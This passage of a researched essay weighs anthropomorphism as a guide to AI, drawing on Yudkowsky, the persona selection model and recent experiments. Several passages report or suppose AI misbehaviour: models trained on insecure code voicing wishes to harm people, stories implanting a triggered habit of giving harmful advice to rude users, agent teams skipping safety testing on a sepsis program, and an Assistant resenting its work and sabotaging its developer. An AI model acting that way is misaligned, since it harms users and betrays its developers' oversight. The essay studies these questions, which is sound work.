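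Barrett and Keil had tried to rule this out in a second study by letting students keep the printed stories in front of them and take as long as they liked. One group read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings with godlike powers, and could reread a description of those powers. The scores below are for the statements about human limitations, as a percentage of each student's score on the plain facts.

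| Main character | Study | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| God | First, stories heard | 45.1% |
| Uncomp | First, stories heard | 59.9% |
| Superman | Second, stories in print | 46.1% |
| God, "radically different from a human" | Second, stories in print | 55.9% |
| God | Second, stories in print | 62.2% |
| God, after a survey about his powers | Second, stories in print | 76.6% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek | Second, stories in print | 92.5% |

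Since students got Mog, Beebo and Swek nearly right, the wording can't make the mistake unavoidable. Westh replies that having a description on the desk is itself a strong cue against the mistake. Both points may be right. A comparison of two of the groups is more useful for thinking about AI. Telling one group to think of God as radically different from a human did not help, while giving another a list of what Mog, Beebo and Swek could do almost eliminated the errors. The groups were small, about 16 students each, and the stories were not about real machines. Still, a general warning against anthropomorphism seems to do little good, while specific facts about the mind in question seem to help a lot. Yudkowsky's chapter does not mention this second study.

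### Cannibal beetles and bug-eyed monsters

Natural selection is a cleaner test of empathic inference because it produces complicated designs without a mind. Until the mid-1960s, some biologists believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, because groups that did so would outlast those that bred freely. But within any group, a fox that breeds freely leaves more descendants than its restrained neighbours, so restraint tends to die out. The biologist Michael J. Wade later created the unusual conditions under which selection between groups can outweigh selection within them. He kept colonies of flour beetles and founded new ones from the least crowded. The colonies got smaller because the adults had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to limit their breeding.

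In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* Yudkowsky asks why the earlier biologists had not thought of cannibalism as a way evolution might limit population. He describes the brain as searching for options its owner would rank highly. Members of a hungry tribe might agree to have one child per couple, but nobody proposes that they all have as many children as possible and eat each other's daughters, because a human brain doesn't generate ideas it would rank so low. Evolution does not use this human ranking. He says the core fallacy of anthropomorphism is expecting "the black box of your brain" to predict something whose causes work quite differently.

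The biologists defended their conclusion with a respectable-looking theory about groups, never by arguing that evolution would do what they would do. Yudkowsky's point is that people who hear "evolution doesn't work like you do" usually look for another argument for their conclusion instead of dropping it and starting again. He says that this has "a fairly heavy subtext" about unfriendly AI, but doesn't elaborate. Wade's beetle experiment makes the subtext fairly plain. He selected for small colonies, and the beetles evolved to keep them small by a method no decent person would have chosen. Someone who gives an AI a target and expects it to reach that target as a kind person would is making the biologists' mistake. One large difference is that an AI might have a part that could listen to an objection, which evolution lacks.

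A separate error can produce the same sort of prediction. Old science-fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky suggests that the artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a property of her, like her height or weight, and so assumed the monster would notice it, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had named this the mind projection fallacy, which means mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a property of the outside world. Jaynes was mostly concerned with probability. A person who says that a coin under a cup has a 50% chance of being heads is describing his own ignorance, since the coin is already heads or tails.

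A person can make that mistake about a coin without imagining another mind, so projection doesn't always involve anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism can also occur without projection, since someone who expects an AI to get bored is using empathic inference but needn't think that boringness is a property of the task. The magazine cover shows both errors, because the artist treats a personal reaction as a fact about the woman and then as the monster's motive.

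Yudkowsky imagines the artist defending the picture by saying that the aliens would discover that human skin is nicer than shell and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an insect that likes shells has no reason to want that change. People sometimes say that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that cruelty is wrong and so become kind. This can be the same mistake, though it need not be if wrongness is a real feature of the world that any intelligence could find. Even then, one would have to explain why the AI would care.

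### How much the size of the map matters

Yudkowsky's most general argument uses a map of all possible minds. Humans fill a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one for all life on Earth, and the rest of the map is other possible minds. The map sits inside a still larger space of optimization processes, which also includes natural selection. He writes in the chapter that the size of this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

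*The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the same map of possible minds, puts the number of minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer at around 2^1,000,000,000,000. A claim about all minds has at least that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does something has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

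The obvious objection is that nobody picks an AI at random from the map of possible minds. Nearly every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, but people still expect the books in a bookshop to be readable. Opponents of evolution make a similar mistake when they calculate that a useful protein had one chance in 10^150 of assembling itself. The blog post *counting arguments and ai* explains that evolution isn't random even though mutation is, because selection keeps what works. Engineers also select, and may well choose designs, tasks and training material that make an AI's mind more humanlike.

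Yudkowsky can accept most of this objection, because it doesn't undermine the essay's advice to ask what a particular mind will do given how it is made. But "most possible minds are alien" doesn't imply "the first powerful AI will probably be alien", because the number of possible minds doesn't determine how likely people are to build each one.

The essay also argues from biology. Humans, petunias and bacteria all use nearly the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, to make the chemical that powers their cells. It has survived about two billion years of evolution because so much else depends on it. Yudkowsky adds that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. In 2008 a reader, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of minds is very large but called this argument invalid, because ATP synthase is only a building block, like a piece of Lego. He compared it to arguing that,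 because every English document contains the word "the", two works of literature from different countries might have less in common than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu.

One reply was that Yudkowsky was talking about history: evolution locks old parts in place, and AI designers have no such inheritance to work around. That is a fair reading, and it explains why living things form a family and AIs need not. But Goetz still seems right about the comparison. We can infer from a shared enzyme that people and petunias have a common ancestor, but not whether or how either of them thinks. Two AIs that both plan ahead could share no code and still resemble each other, and a human planner, in the ways that matter for predicting what they will do.

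*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, warns against both anthropomorphism and the opposite mistake of expecting an AI to behave like an ordinary machine, such as a runaway lawnmower. It then predicts an AI that is indifferent to people and likely to kill them as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. Rejecting empathic inference gives no reason to expect indifference in particular, so the case for that prediction has to come from how training shapes what an AI pursues.

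## Does the warning hold for AI trained on human writing?

In his warnings, written between 2001 and 2008, Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would share no history with people. Today's best-known AI systems are language models, which are connected to humanity, though not genetically. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and then usually train it further to act as an assistant. Learning what angry people write and do helps a model predict how an angry letter continues. AI that copies human reactions from literature, which Yudkowsky mentioned in a footnote in 2001, is now typical.

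### Kasparov's mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares knew all this in 2025 and still warned against anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* also warns against what they call mechanomorphism, which is treating an AI as a mere machine. It illustrates each error with a bad argument for a conclusion they accept, that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. The anthropomorphic argument is that AIs will resent having worked without pay and take revenge. They object that a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that makes humans vengeful. The mechanomorphic argument is that an AI will blindly carry on with its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else. They reply that an AI good at predicting the world would know what people wanted, even if it didn't care. *The Matrix* combines the two errors, because its machines are cold, as machines are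 supposed to be, but are disgusted by human emotion.

The longest example Yudkowsky and Soares give is about chess. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, and asked whether the interviewer could imagine one writing poetry or conducting the interview. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching vast numbers of positions and scoring them fairly crudely. It had no feeling for pawn structure and no desire to win. Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov had imagined a human player without the inspiration, which would make his mistake another kind of anthropomorphism.

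A very human-looking chess move can come from a process quite unlike a human's. The same could be true of language models, since predicting someone doesn't require resembling them. A sober barman can often guess what a drunk will say next. But nobody trained Deep Blue to predict people, so there was less reason to expect its workings to resemble a person's than there is with language models.

### The assistant as a character

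In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong argued against the warning, writing that an AI would need human language to become very intelligent. Real thinking in language, the commenter argued, takes so many human capacities that it rules out most possible designs. They also thought humanlike AI would be easier to build and more useful, so the supposed bias of expecting it would be self-fulfilling. They expected engineers to build it by loosely copying the brain, which isn't what happened, but the point about language looks better now than it did then.

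Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, have since developed a theory of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that if a story has Linda ask David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model can't predict the next paragraph well without representing what each of them wants. A model therefore learns to simulate many different characters as it learns to predict text. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They accept that attributing beliefs and goals to the underlying network may be a mistake, but they think it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with Linda and David.

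Their best evidence concerns behavior that models were not directly trained to produce. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests and found that it also began to express a wish to harm people. Nearly the same training did not have this effect when the requests in the examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is only being helpful. They compare a child praised for bullying with a child praised for playing a bully in the school play. They offered this explanation after the results were known, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the difference from the code alone.

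*Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports another part of the theory. It found that a simple detector could identify emotional content from a model's internal activity as accurately before assistant training as after it, so the model must have learned from text to represent emotion. This doesn't show that emotion drives what the model does, since a reader can recognise grief in a novel without grieving.

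Some mistakes look less human. Marks and colleagues mention models that treat 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and a Claude model that worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct but then began its answer with "No". They attribute these mistakes to the network's limited abilities, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because behavior that looks human can be attributed to the character and any other behavior to the network.

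The researchers are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the network is neutral, like an operating system on which the character runs. On the opposite view, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and can take it off. One of their experiments rules out the simplest version of the neutral view by showing that the Assistant's preferences can affect text the model writes as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin, with heads meaning a probability problem and tails a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many such pairs, the same model before assistant training was usually close to even.

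The two camps disagree most directly about the AI that works without pay. Marks and colleagues warn that if the Assistant believes people have forced it to do menial work, the network may portray it as resentful, and it may sabotage its developer. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that nobody may assume this without further argument. Marks and colleagues provide one, which requires only that the network has learned what mistreated people tend to do, not that it has circuits for vengefulness. In *persona selection model*, a short announcement of the theory, Anthropic adds that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

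*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested how easily fictional people can change the Assistant. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until someone insults him, after which he slips in something harmful. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained on harmless stories alone did so in 0.9% of conversations where the user turned rude.

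In another experiment, a helpful character talked about bees when told not to do something, and a dismissive character talked about crows. With the animals swapped in half the runs, the model adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. It also copied helpers more often when their cups or sweatshirts were from elite universities than when they were from other universities (49.6% against 21.7%), although the university played no part in the stories.

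Under the theory, the Assistant should take after characters it resembles. But these characters were all human and the Assistant still identified itself as an AI, which the researchers think may conflict with the theory. The difficulty seems to be that a story about a kind colleague who mentions bees is no evidence about the Assistant. A person who had written thousands of such stories wouldn't start bringing up bees at work either. Thinking about human character helps to predict which traits a model will absorb, but does little to predict that it will absorb them so readily.

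### Researchers' words and users' feelings

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, have a different complaint about human comparisons, which is that researchers who rely on them overlook other possibilities. They first measured how common such language is in more than 250,000 abstracts of research papers. For each sentence about a model or system, they hid its name and had a small language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap:

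score = log [ P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun) ]

An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero, meaning that "he" or "she" fits better than "it". Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share of such abstracts rose from 34% to 40% in computer science, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on language models. In an older collection of work on language technology, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. One sentence is a lenient threshold, and the counts don't measure whether the anthropomorphic wording was wrong.

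Ibrahim and Cheng argue that anthropomorphism holds research back, using examples of five assumptions, such as that models should work in human ways or that tests designed for people suit models. Developers usually feed text to a model in word-like pieces, which seem natural to people but make the model sensitive to spelling errors, and feeding it raw bytes may work better. Models often improve when they reason step by step in words, but they might do even better by reasoning in their internal numbers. Ibrahim and Cheng grant that human analogies have led to advances, including step-by-step reasoning, and want researchers to look beyond them as well. This is compatible with the persona selection model, which is about predicting the assistants that companies already build.

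Ordinary users have a different problem, which is that they can become attached to chatbots. *‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026), an article from a rock art institute in Johannesburg, traces this attachment to the same capacities that led people to find spirits in landscapes. When users read a patient, helpful reply, they imagine the care they would have felt in writing it, even when they know that a machine produced it. Societies that believed in spirits also had taboos and duties that governed dealings with them, and the article argues that chatbot users have the feeling but no such rules. It cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of problematic attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million users.

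The argument relies partly on an evolved tendency to detect agents that aren't there, but Willard and Russell-Wilks found no good evidence for such a tendency. It also assumes that the chatbot has no inner life. People would presumably feel a presence whether or not there was one, so the feeling is poor evidence either way, and finding out would require examining the machine itself.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

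Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Together they gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

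Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the calculations. Anyone who put themselves in the model's place would have predicted its explanation but not its method. Even on short prompts, the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, and it can introduce artefacts. But the general finding doesn't depend on one tool or company. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm.

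But people also give false accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered evidence that people often explain their choices confidently and wrongly. The arithmetic result is a bigger problem for anyone who takes a model's reports about itself at face value than for the persona selection model, which attributes the explanation to the Assistant and can attribute the arithmetic to the network.

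### Nobody's job

Human psychology seems to be a better guide to groups of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the models had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model.

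Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. It shrank to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours, which therefore explain about 84% of it.

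Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, 85% of students who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure went for help before it ended, but only 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. A human manager might also try the remedy that worked for the AI teams. Putting one coder in charge of safety and having the manager write a safety document first brought them back to the single agent's level.

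A less human explanation is that the agents were keeping to their tasks. Developers train these models to do that, and each coder had been given one part of the program. An agent that does only its own part will miss faults in the whole, even if it doesn't assume that someone else will deal with them. Telling every coder to fix any safety problem, whichever part it came from, did not close the gap. That counts somewhat against this explanation, though a coder who never ran the whole program would have had nothing to fix. An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the agents' tasks the same and varying only how many other agents they believe have seen the problem. That number, which affects how human bystanders act, shouldn't affect an agent that is only keeping to its task.

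The prediction was also less reliable than the sepsis result suggests. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five models. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Someone who knew how bystanders behave could have guessed that teams would do worse, but could not have guessed which teams or by how much.

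### Telling the explanations apart

The widest comparison of models with people is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It uses about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measures how much probability each model gave to what the participant did. Models trained only to predict text did better than the same models after further training. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even though the versions without that training got better at predicting people.

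Marks and colleagues expected that much longer assistant training might weaken their theory, although they hadn't seen this happen during 2025. The trend in Qwen could be a sign of it. But the Assistant is supposed to be a knowledgeable helper, who wouldn't answer like the average participant. A model that stopped making common reasoning errors would therefore look less human in this test but could still behave like a character. Asking a model to play an ordinary person doesn't remove the difference either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that instructions to act as a human participant had little effect on how models chose what to practise.

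Even when a model responds as a person would, the cause can be hard to establish. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less so after a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model in a state like anxiety from one that has only learned how people react to such texts.

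They recommend inducing a state in the machine through what happens to it, without describing that state in its input, and then testing a case where the rival explanations predict different results. To test the unpaid AI this way, researchers might give an agent long, dull work and throw away the results regardless of quality. A second copy would do the same work and have just as much of it thrown away, but only when it was bad. Neither would read anything about unfairness or revenge. Supporters of each explanation would write down before the experiment what they expect the agents to do next, and other models would make forecasts from the transcripts.

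If the first agent alone began to sabotage its work, in ways the forecasts had missed, that would be some evidence of a process shared with people. If sabotage appeared only when the situation resembled a familiar story, and stopped when researchers suppressed the resentful character inside the network, the persona selection model would have passed a hard test. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would gain the most support if behaviour followed whatever training had rewarded, regardless of how the agent had been treated.

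A developer worried about sabotage might not care whether the resentment was real or performed, since the damage would be the same. The difference matters in situations that no human has written about, where a machine performing resentment would have no examples to imitate. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but the results were inconclusive.
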